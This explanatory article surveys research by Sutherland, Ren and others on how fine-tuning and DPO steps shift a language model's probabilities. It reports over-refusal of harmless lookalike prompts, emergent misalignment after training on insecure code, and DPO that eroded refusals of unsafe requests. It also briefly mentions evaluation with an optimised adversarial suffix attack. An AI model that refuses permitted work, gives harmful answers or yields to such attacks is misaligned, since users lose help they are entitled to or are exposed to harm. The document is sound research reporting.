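# Danica Sutherland's research and what it implies for fine-tuning and aligning language models

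## How does one training step change a model's other answers?

Danica J. Sutherland is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Amii, a research institute in Alberta. She earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016 and worked at University College London and TTI-Chicago before joining UBC. Much of her research concerns kernel methods, which learn from a numerical measure of how similar two inputs are. According to her CIFAR profile, *Danica J. Sutherland*, a major line of her research seeks representations that reveal whether two datasets differ, such as medical images from treatment and control groups. Yi (Joshua) Ren came to UBC after a master's degree at Edinburgh and completed his doctorate under her supervision in September 2025. Earlier that year, the International Conference on Learning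 Representations (ICLR) named Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) an Outstanding Paper, one of three from 3,704 accepted submissions, according to UBC Computer Science's *PhD Candidate Yi (Joshua) Ren and Professor Danica Sutherland Recognized*.

Ren and Sutherland use "learning dynamics" to mean how an update on one training example changes the model's predictions on other examples. In *Local Learning Dynamics Helps Explain (Post-)Training Behaviour*, a talk at the Mila institute in Montreal, Sutherland (2025) proposed using "a local understanding of training steps" to explain what happens over a whole training run. She listed knowledge distillation, fine-tuning and particularly preference tuning as applications. Ren and Sutherland use "alignment" to mean matching a model's outputs to human preferences.

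### Logits, losses and training methods

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, $z$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, $\pi$, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others, even if the training example had nothing to do with them.

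Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate, $\eta$, controls how far they move.

Pretraining does this on a vast quantity of text, and everything afterwards is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model sees example responses and training raises their probability; the loss is minus the log-probability of the response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Its loss is

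$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, typically the result of SFT, the function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference restrains the model. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, common for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a checker scores them, and training rewards or penalises each response relative to the group's average.

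These methods also differ in where the responses come from. Off-policy training uses responses collected beforehand from people or another model, while on-policy training uses responses the current model has just produced. The model is therefore more likely to assign low probability to off-policy responses, which matters a lot when training lowers a response's probability.

### The formula for a single step

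Much of the theory of neural networks assumes that training starts from random parameters and continues until the model converges. Fine-tuning instead starts from a pretrained model, whose existing probabilities affect the rest of training, and usually makes few updates. Practitioners also tend to stop when performance on held-out data stops improving, so a theorem about convergence may not describe the model they use.

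In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) adds that variants of DPO and GRPO have appeared too fast for rigorous theory to keep up. He argues for a "physics-like" approach, which accepts approximations if they predict the trends. The thesis therefore studies one update instead of a full training run, and the effect of one example on one other instead of performance on a dataset.

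Call the example used for the update $x_u$, with label $y_u$, and the example on which one observes the result $x_o$. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, derived the first version of the formula, for changes in a classifier's probabilities. It was Sutherland, Ren records, who brought the neural tangent kernel into it. The version for log-probabilities is

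$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) = -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The left side is a list with one entry for each of the $V$ possible outputs. The right side follows because a small change in the parameters changes the log-probabilities on $x_o$ by roughly their gradient times that change. In gradient descent, the parameter change is $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss on $x_u$. Both gradients pass through the logits, so the chain rule splits each into two factors, and regrouping these factors gives $A$, $K$ and $G$. The leftover term is of order $\eta^2$ provided the gradients stay bounded, so halving the learning rate halves the main effect but reduces the error to about a quarter.

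$G$ determines how strongly the update pushes each output up or down. Under the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the log-probability of the correct label), it equals the prediction minus the target, $\pi(x_u) - e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ has a one at the label and zeros elsewhere. Because the formula has a minus sign, the update pushes the label up and every other output down in proportion to its current probability. Once the model gives the label a probability of 99 per cent, $G$ is close to zero. Changing the training method mainly changes $G$. Ren and Sutherland find that SFT and DPO have the same $A$ and a similar $K$, but DPO's $G$ also pushes down the rejected response, which causes what they call the squeezing effect.

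$K$ carries the push from one example to another. It is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), a table of $V \times V$ numbers:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, \big(\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\big)^\top$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one for a logit on $x_o$ and one for a logit on $x_u$. If the entry is large and positive, a parameter change that raises one logit raises the other too. If it is near zero, changing one logit barely changes the other. The overall size of the table therefore measures how similar the two examples are for this network at this point in training, though a person might judge their similarity differently. How widely the theory applies depends largely on whether $K$ stays stable as the parameters change.

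The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, converts changes in the logits on $x_o$ into changes in log-probabilities. It does this by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities $\pi$, from each one. To first order, each probability changes by its current value times the change in its logarithm. Because the weighted average is zero after the subtraction, the gains and losses in probability cancel and the total stays at one. The October 2024 version of the paper prints the written-out matrix transposed, but Ren's thesis has it correctly.

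In an invented example, a classifier knows only the digits 4, 9 and 0, and trains on a picture of a 4 to which it currently assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The push, $-G$, is then $(0.5, -0.3, -0.2)$. The classifier gives a picture of a 9 probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. If $\eta K$ is 0.2 between matching logits and zero between different ones, the training step changes the logits for this second picture by $(0.10, -0.06, -0.04)$. The average of these changes, weighted by probability, is $-0.043$, and subtracting it leaves changes in log-probability of about $(0.143, -0.017, 0.003)$. So the probability of "4" on the picture of a 9 rises from 10 to about 11.4 per cent, while "9" falls from 85 to about 83.6. The probability of "0" rises very slightly although its logit fell, because the logit of "9", which has most of the probability, fell further.

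Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the same effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small image network called LeNet. After an update on a 4, the probability of "4" goes up for other pictures of a 4, as one would hope. It also goes up for a picture of a 9, where "4" is the wrong answer, because the two digits look alike to the network. For a 0, which resembles a 4 much less, Ren shows almost no change. (He used a large learning rate to make the differences visible, so the size of the jump in his plots is not typical.)

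These small pushes add up over many passes through the data. The network gives pictures of 4s some extra probability of being a "9", and the same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5. Ren notes that the pattern gradually disappears as the network approaches convergence. This is a fair reason to study the network midway through training, since an analysis of the converged network would find little trace of the effect.

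The one-step formula needs an extension for language models, because they output a sequence of tokens, each depending on those before it, rather than a single label as a classifier does. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, avoids the extension by applying the formula only to the first token of the response.

### From one step to a learning path

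Each training step changes $A$, $K$ and $G$ for the next. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that single-update analyses of reinforcement learning give fine-grained insight into probability changes but miss how the model's behaviour evolves over many updates. It instead tracks the probabilities of the most likely tokens throughout training. Ren extends the single-step analysis by adding up the pushes over one full pass through the data, treating $A$ and $K$ as fixed during that pass. The formula alone cannot show that this approximation is good, so the evidence has to come from cases where the summed pushes explain a trajectory observed during training.

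The 2022 paper is about knowledge distillation, in which a "teacher" network trains on the labels and a "student" network then trains on the teacher's output probabilities. The student can outperform the teacher even when both have the same design and the same data. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how a teacher that had seen only the ordinary labels could supply better ones. They built an artificial dataset with three classes, for which they could calculate the true probability of each class at every point, and tracked the network's predictions for individual examples during training.

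The network's predictions for easy examples moved straight to their labels. When an example had an unlikely or wrong label, its prediction followed a zig-zag path, moving first towards the true probabilities, which the network had never seen, and only later towards the given label.

In each pass through the data, a picture of a horse mislabelled "plane" receives one update from its own label and many from other pictures. Most of those pictures have a small $K$ with it and barely affect its prediction. Other pictures of horses have a large $K$ with it, and most are labelled correctly, so together they move the prediction towards "horse". Early in training, the network's predictions are uncertain and $G$ is large for every picture, so the other horse pictures outweigh the single wrong label. As the network learns those pictures, their $G$ shrinks and so does their influence. The mislabelled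 picture still has a large gap between prediction and label, so its own updates begin to dominate and the network eventually memorises the wrong label.

This explanation comes from the formula and assumes that similar inputs mostly have the right labels. It has firmer support in a simpler setting, where Liu and colleagues proved in 2020 that a similar pattern occurs in a particular linear model with some mislabelled data, and that stopping training at a suitable early point gives better predictions than continuing. Ren and colleagues discovered that paper only after finishing their own, and they credit it. In realistic image networks, the raw path of a hard example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fluctuates so much that the zig-zag appears only after smoothing.

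The smoothing led to a practical method, Filter-KD, in which the student learns from a running average of the teacher's predictions. Ren reports a negligible gain in accuracy over ordinary training on CIFAR-10, from 95.34 to 95.63 per cent, and a larger one on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, from 78.07 to 80.09. The method helped most when the labels were unreliable. On the TinyImageNet photographs, with a fifth of the labels deliberately flipped, it raised accuracy from 30.52 to 40.81 per cent. Stopping the teacher's training early, without averaging, gave 36.55. In the CIFAR experiments the advantage faded at very high noise, as the explanation predicts, because once most of the neighbours are mislabelled too, their combined influence no longer favours the correct label.

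## Why does supervised fine-tuning make untaught answers more likely?

Supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of responses the model wasn't trained on, both to the same prompt and to other prompts, much as training LeNet on a picture of a 4 changed its prediction for a 9. To trace those changes, Ren and Sutherland had to extend the one-step formula to whole responses.

### From one label to a whole response

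A language model's probability for a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on all the earlier tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

This dependence makes the formula awkward to apply, because when a model writes freely, a different early token changes the input for every later one. Two standard features of training remove the difficulty. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the dataset, whatever it would have written itself. The causal mask stops the network from using any later token. The network can therefore take the prompt and the full response as one input, $\chi$, and produce the logits for all $L$ positions together, as if it were giving one picture $L$ separate labels. Ren then gets the change at position $m$ of an observed response by adding up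 the pushes from every position of the training response:

$$\big[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)\big]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[A(\chi_o)\big]_m \big[K(\chi_o, \chi_u)\big]_{m,l} \big[G(\chi_u)\big]_l + O(\eta^2)$$

The factors are the same as before, except that $K$ now compares one prompt and its response with another prompt and response, so the formula also covers two different responses to the same prompt. For example, suppose the training response is "What do you mean by cheating?" Making "cheating" more likely after "What do you mean by" should also make it more likely after "Could you clarify what you mean by" if the network's gradients at those two positions are similar.

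Teacher forcing limits what the results can show. In use, a model continues its own text rather than the dataset's, so a fixed response can become more likely without the model ever writing it.

### Fourteen responses to each prompt

There are too many possible responses to track, so Ren and Sutherland picked 14 kinds and recorded their log-probabilities during training. They drew 5,000 examples at random from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two public collections of prompts with a preferred and a rejected response, and fine-tuned on the preferred responses alone. They took the measurements on 500 of these prompts. The models were Pythia, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. All are very small by current standards, though Ren reports that the trends were quite consistent across them.

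One prompt is "How do you cheat in poker?" The preferred response asks what the user means by cheating, while the rejected one muses about the topic. Nine of the 14 kinds of response are replies to the prompt or variations on them: the preferred and rejected responses, the model's own answer from before fine-tuning, and three rewrites each of the preferred and rejected responses. The model wrote one rewrite of each, and ChatGPT wrote the other two. One ChatGPT rewrite keeps the meaning ("Could you clarify what you mean by cheating?"), and the other keeps the form but changes the meaning ("What do you mean by playing?").

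Three more kinds are proper English but irrelevant: the preferred response to a different training prompt, the preferred response to a prompt from the test set, and a random sentence about a dancing purple cat. The remaining two are scrambled strings of words.

The preferred response gained probability throughout training. Its rewrites and the rejected response, which SFT never uses, gained probability at first and then lost it. The scrambled strings lost probability from the start.

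Ren attributes these curves to two effects. Each update makes responses similar to the training response more likely, while the training response's own gain in probability makes all other responses less likely. The first effect is stronger early on, but it weakens as $G$ shrinks, and the probability of the similar responses then begins to fall. A scrambled string has such a small $K$ that little besides the second effect changes its probability.

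This account fits the curves, but it does not determine when they should change direction. The downward push and the upward pull come from the same updates, so both weaken as $G$ shrinks. Which is stronger depends on $K$ at each token, which Ren does not calculate.

The timing also gives the account some support. The test-set response should resemble the training responses more than the purple cat does, since it is also a helpful reply. Training should therefore push its probability up more strongly, and the probability should start falling later. Ren generally found this later fall across the models. However, he inferred the similarity from the kind of text, and such inferences can be wrong. A network may treat two texts by the same language model as very similar even if their meanings are unrelated.

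Ren connects the early rise of so many responses to a concern other researchers had raised, that SFT alone is not enough for alignment. A rejected response is usually fluent and on topic, and often differs from the preferred one only in tone or judgement. The SFT loss has no term that lowers the rejected response's probability, so early training makes both responses more likely. If training stops early, the model may give the rejected response more probability than it did at the start. That would not make the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, which has also gained probability. But it is a reason to add training that explicitly lowers the probability of rejected responses, as DPO does, although this causes damage of its own.

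### Answering one question with another's answer

When the preferred response to another training prompt was placed after the wrong prompt, it kept gaining probability until the end of training, though more slowly than the correct response. The probability of the test-set response, which is just as irrelevant to the prompt, rose and then fell.

The model also trains on the first of these responses, paired with its own prompt, but never on the test-set response. Call the two training prompts A and B. Training on A with its own answer slightly raises the probability of B's answer after A, because the two answers are similar. Training on B with B's answer raises that probability again, and this second increase is larger if A and B are about similar things. The test-set response doesn't get the second increase.

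Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why fine-tuning strengthens certain hallucinations in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from its answer to another. Ren illustrates the idea with a case from Ravichander and colleagues (2025). A user asks for a Python function that uses the library scikit-learn to calculate the F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model's code tries to import a function called "fscore" from the library, which has no such function, so the program fails. The name may come from forum posts about the library that use "fscore" loosely.

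Ren and Sutherland call the explanation hypothetical. Ren limits it to this one type of hallucination and says others may have different causes. He draws no firm conclusion about remedies but suggests that more explicit prompts might help, for example by separating executable code from casual discussion.

The example also differs from the experiment because Ravichander and colleagues define this type of hallucination by facts in the pretraining data, whereas Ren and Sutherland measured the effect of fine-tuning data. Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of whole misplaced answers, which can rise from an extremely low level without producing a single hallucination. A direct test would vary how similar the training prompts are and count the resulting errors.

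### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Spillover from safety training shows up in what models write. When developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, it also starts refusing harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to this problem, known as over-refusal.

Its experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful prompts, refusals of harmless lookalikes rose too, to above 20 per cent. Even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached a refusal probability of about 10 per cent in the smallest model during the early and middle parts of training. (This figure is the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases.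 The model could still answer normally.)

The researchers then estimated $K$ between 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. A full calculation would be too large, so they used only the most likely tokens and a subset of the parameters. The similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high before safety training and stayed high during it. Training on each refusal therefore kept making the model more likely to refuse the lookalikes.

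The paper also tests this after-the-fact explanation by changing the similarity. Before safety training, a short stage called DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement) trains the model to separate 250 lookalikes from 500 harmful prompts in its activations at a middle layer. This substantially lowered $K$ between the two groups. After ordinary safety training, models that had gone through DCR answered far more of the lookalikes.

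The fairest test is OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 lookalike prompts, because the DCR stage had used prompts from another of the benchmarks, XSTest. With DCR, the larger Qwen model answered 71 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts, up from 34, and Llama answered 85 per cent, up from 59. Adding lookalikes with proper answers to the safety training data instead raised Qwen only to 53 per cent and did not improve Llama's rate. DCR slightly reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts, from 95 to 94 per cent for Qwen and from 93 to 91 for Llama. It also lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 56 to 51 per cent.

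These results are good evidence that similarity inside the model matters, but they cannot isolate $K$ as the cause because DCR also changes the activations in other ways. The paper's theoretical link between activations and $K$ is weaker, so the case for DCR rests on the experiments. In the proof, one quantity is at most an average, and that average is at least the activation similarity. These two bounds do not imply the paper's conclusion that the quantity is at most the activation similarity.

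### Can gradient similarity predict spillover?

To predict spillover, one has to measure similarity before training and compare it with what happens afterwards. Emergent misalignment is a hard test of such predictions. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This largely didn't happen when the same sort of code was presented as material for a security course.

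Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ranked 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. Their score is the chance that a random insecure example ranks above a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Once the models had become misaligned, the score was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, compared with 0.552 and 0.431 before fine-tuning. Gradient similarity could therefore connect the insecure code to the harmful answers after the models became misaligned, but would have given little or no warning beforehand.

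This makes it harder to rely on a single measurement of the kernel before fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel's direction barely changes during language model fine-tuning, and that its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stays above 0.99. But a kernel can be that stable overall and still change in the small part that matters for a rare behaviour.

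*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also uses gradients to seek an explanation, comparing 400 insecure-code examples with 400 educational ones in an instruction-tuned model. It subtracts the average from each column of the similarity table, so a negative entry means that two examples are less alike than average, not necessarily that they push the model in opposite directions.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how the first training step would shift probability from aligned to misaligned answers on unrelated questions, using one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The calculation is an inner product of gradients, similar to $K$, although the optimizer uses only the sign of each training gradient. It predicted which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

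Most of that success came from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The first step on insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on educational code, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared. The gradient from an ordinary chat dataset pointed more closely towards the misaligned answers than the gradient from insecure code did. Nadaf had forecast changes in probability, and the small difference between the two code datasets did not translate into the expected difference in what the models wrote. After training, a judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers from the insecure-code models as misaligned, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of those from the educational-code models.

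Other researchers predict spillover from a model's activations instead of its gradients. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a training set and added the average to its activations while it answered test questions. For data that secretly encouraged a fondness for pandas, they predicted that the model would name pandas as its favourite animal 25.8 per cent of the time, and after fine-tuning it did so 30 per cent of the time. For Ronald Reagan they predicted 22 per cent, and the result was 98.4 per cent. For New York they predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83 per cent, but the rate fell to 3.4 per cent. They tried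 adding the average at several strengths and reported the best result, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be as a forecast.

Gradient similarity has done better at the broader task of choosing which data to remove. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They removed the top-scoring fifth, fine-tuned three other small models on the rest, and attacked each one by adding an optimised string of tokens to harmful requests. Compared with training on the full dataset, this filtering lowered the attack's success rate from 47.7 to 37 per cent for Qwen, from 38 to 30 per cent for Llama and from 48 to 41 per cent for Olmo. When they instead removed the fifth of examples that a language model judged least safe from their content, the rates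 were 47.3, 39 and 46 per cent. But when they removed 40 per cent of the data by gradient similarity, the attack on Llama succeeded 39 per cent of the time, about as often as with no filtering.

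## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. By 2024 several research groups had reported this, and the decline was steeper after longer SFT. The lost probability must go to other responses, and Ren and Sutherland studied which ones gain it.

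### The two terms in DPO's gradient

For a preference pair, the one-step formula has two terms where SFT has one. Leaving out the sum over token positions, Ren and Sutherland obtain

$$\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o) \approx -\eta\, A(\chi_o)\big[K(\chi_o, \chi^+)\, G^+ - K(\chi_o, \chi^-)\, G^-\big]$$

$$G^+ = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi^+) - y^+\big), \qquad G^- = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi^-) - y^-\big)$$

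Here $\chi^+$ is the prompt with the preferred response and $\chi^-$ the prompt with the rejected one. Both terms are ordinary SFT gradients scaled by $\beta(1-a)$, but the second is subtracted, which makes it a negative gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability. The factor $a$ is the output of the function $\sigma$ in DPO's loss. It equals 0.5 when the model is identical to the reference model, and approaches 1 as the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Training therefore gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

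This factor offers little protection to a model that trains on unlikely rejected responses. A pair whose rejected response is wildly improbable starts at $a = 0.5$ like any other pair. The factor also shrinks slowly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the preferred response must gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the push falls to a fifth of its initial strength. (For two responses of 200 tokens, that is about 12 per cent per token.)

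### What a penalty does to the other outputs

To see what the negative gradient does by itself, Ren and Sutherland analyse a softmax classifier with fixed features, in which only the last layer learns. It multiplies a feature vector $h$ by a weight matrix to get the logits. A step that penalises output $y$ then changes the logits by

$$\Delta z = \eta \lVert h \rVert^2 (\pi - e_y)$$

The penalised output's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that output already has. As before, the softmax subtracts the average change, weighted by probability. That average is proportional to $\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_y$, so for a small step any output $i$ other than $y$ gains probability only if

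$$\pi_i > \sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_y$$

The threshold is high when the model strongly favours one output and the penalised output is unlikely. The most likely of the remaining outputs always exceeds it, but the others may not.

Suppose a model gives four outputs the probabilities below, and take a step size of 1 and a feature vector of length 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
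| After penalising D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After penalising A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Penalising D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point. B and C, which were not in the training example, lose about 9.5 points between them, and A gains more than 10. The threshold is about 0.53, and only A exceeds it. When the same step penalises A instead, the threshold is negative, so all three other outputs gain.

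Ren and Sutherland call the shift towards A in the first case the squeezing effect. They prove that the penalised output becomes less probable and the most likely alternative becomes more probable, but they describe what happens to the other outputs as trends. In off-policy DPO, many of the rejected response's tokens are likely to be in D's position.

### Where the probability goes during DPO

Ren tested this account by fine-tuning a model with SFT for ten epochs (passes through the data), then continuing with DPO and tracking the same kinds of response as in the SFT experiments. With prolonged DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability. Unrelated responses, including scrambled strings of words, also lost probability, and much faster than they had during SFT. Scrambled strings resemble neither response in the training pair, so their decline suggests that DPO lowers the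 probability of nearly every response.

To find where the missing probability went, Ren built a sequence from the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The probability of this sequence rose throughout DPO, as did that of a sequence built the same way from a scrambled response. Because of teacher forcing, each token follows from the response's words and not from the sequence's own earlier tokens, so neither sequence need be grammatical or anything the model would write. These increases show that the model's predictions became more concentrated on its top choices.

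Ren connects this concentration to repetitive output, since a model that assigns too much probability to a few common tokens can get stuck in a loop. One of his DPO-trained models repeatedly thanked the user for using it, and another produced a long string of questions beginning "What if it makes you". These examples illustrate the idea, but he does not show that squeezing caused the loops.

He explains why the preferred response becomes less likely by adding up how each training update affects its probability. Updates on the preferred response itself raise it strongly, and updates on its rejected partner lower it somewhat. Updates on each of the thousands of other rejected responses in the dataset also lower it a little, through squeezing. As DPO makes rejected responses less likely, each further penalty squeezes harder, although the factor $\beta(1-a)$ works against this.

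### Do the two pushes cancel?

A serious objection to the squeezing explanation is that DPO always pairs the penalty on the rejected response with a positive gradient on the preferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, proved that the preferred response cannot lose probability in the fixed-feature setting if both responses are single tokens. The positive gradient changes the logits in proportion to $e_{y^+} - \pi$ and the negative one in proportion to $\pi - e_{y^-}$. When these are equally strong, $\pi$ cancels and the sum is $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and the others don't change. In the example above, preferring C to D would raise C from 9 to about 21 per cent and lower A from 70 to 61, the opposite of squeezing.

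Ren accepts the calculation and replies that real responses are longer than one token. For example, if the two responses are "I think" and "I don't believe", the model predicts "think" and "don't" from the same context, so the cancellation works there. From the next token on, the contexts differ and the cancellation weakens. Over a long response, the remaining squeezing can build up.

He illustrated this with a toy language model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens, each with a fixed, random feature vector, and predicts each token from the previous one alone. He trained the model on random sequences of equal length, using positive updates for some and negative updates for others. Positive updates alone made the predictions flatter, because each update raised the probability of a different token. With positive and negative updates of equal size, the predictions became more peaked, because the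 negative updates kept moving probability towards whichever tokens were already likely. The most likely token sometimes changed during training.

In the toy model, pairing the updates does not always remove the squeezing effect. The model cannot show how much of the decline in real DPO comes from squeezing, and Ren's reply does not cover the simplest experiments by Razin and colleagues. They trained language models on a single prompt with one-token responses, so the contexts never diverged, yet the preferred token lost probability in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that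 gained most.

Their explanation is that training also changes the features. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden embedding, a list of numbers, and compares it with a vector for each token to get the logits. To separate "No" from "Never", training moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their two vectors, which cancels whatever the vectors have in common. The embedding can then move in a direction that has little to do with "No", and any token whose vector points that way gets a higher logit, even one with the opposite meaning.

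For longer responses, they derived a score that measures how similar the model finds the two halves of a pair. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen at five levels of this score. The preferred responses gained probability at low scores but lost it at higher ones, and the losses grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

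Both explanations can be right, since squeezing depends on how unlikely the rejected response is and the CHES account on how similar the two responses are. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing becomes more complicated when positive and negative updates act together. Likelihood displacement is the observed fall, or unexpectedly small rise, in the preferred response's likelihood, and squeezing is one proposed cause of it. A later paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treats the two terms as names for the same phenomenon. It traces the problem to negative gradients that make prediction errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

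### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tested how displacement affects safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both responses had the same label, the preferred one was chosen using a reward model.

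DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training therefore penalised one refusal in favour of another much like it, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Training separately on pairs of harmful answers caused a similar drop.

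Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are universal, and note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following.

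### Making the rejected response less unlikely

If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, one remedy is to make the rejected response more likely before penalising it. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both responses in each pair before the usual DPO. The tracked responses lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the sequence of most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began.

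To test whether the answers improved, they asked ChatGPT and Claude to compare them with answers from the standard procedure. Before DPO, the new method won only 47 per cent of comparisons with each judge, as expected of a model that had just been trained on rejected answers. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude. With Claude, however, it won only 52 per cent after two epochs and 54 per cent after six, so the advantage is less certain than the four-epoch results alone would indicate. Both methods still produced some repetitive answers.

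The method also teaches the model to produce text that someone has marked as worse. Ren considers this generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse, but he warns that if the response contains harmful material, DPO may not fully remove what the model learned from it. He suggests removing the sensitive parts first, or running SFT on a variety of acceptable answers instead, so that the rejected response is no longer so unlikely.

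On-policy training has a similar benefit without teaching the model bad answers, because penalising a response the model has just written is more like penalising A than penalising D in the example. Ren uses this to explain why SPIN succeeds, a DPO variant that treats the model's own answers as rejected and the dataset's answers as preferred.

The refusal experiment shows why it is not enough to use responses the model is already likely to produce. The pairs that made the models less safe came from the models themselves, so the responses were likely enough, but the two in each pair were too similar. When Razin and colleagues trained instead on responses from a range of other models, labeled by human raters, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not fall.

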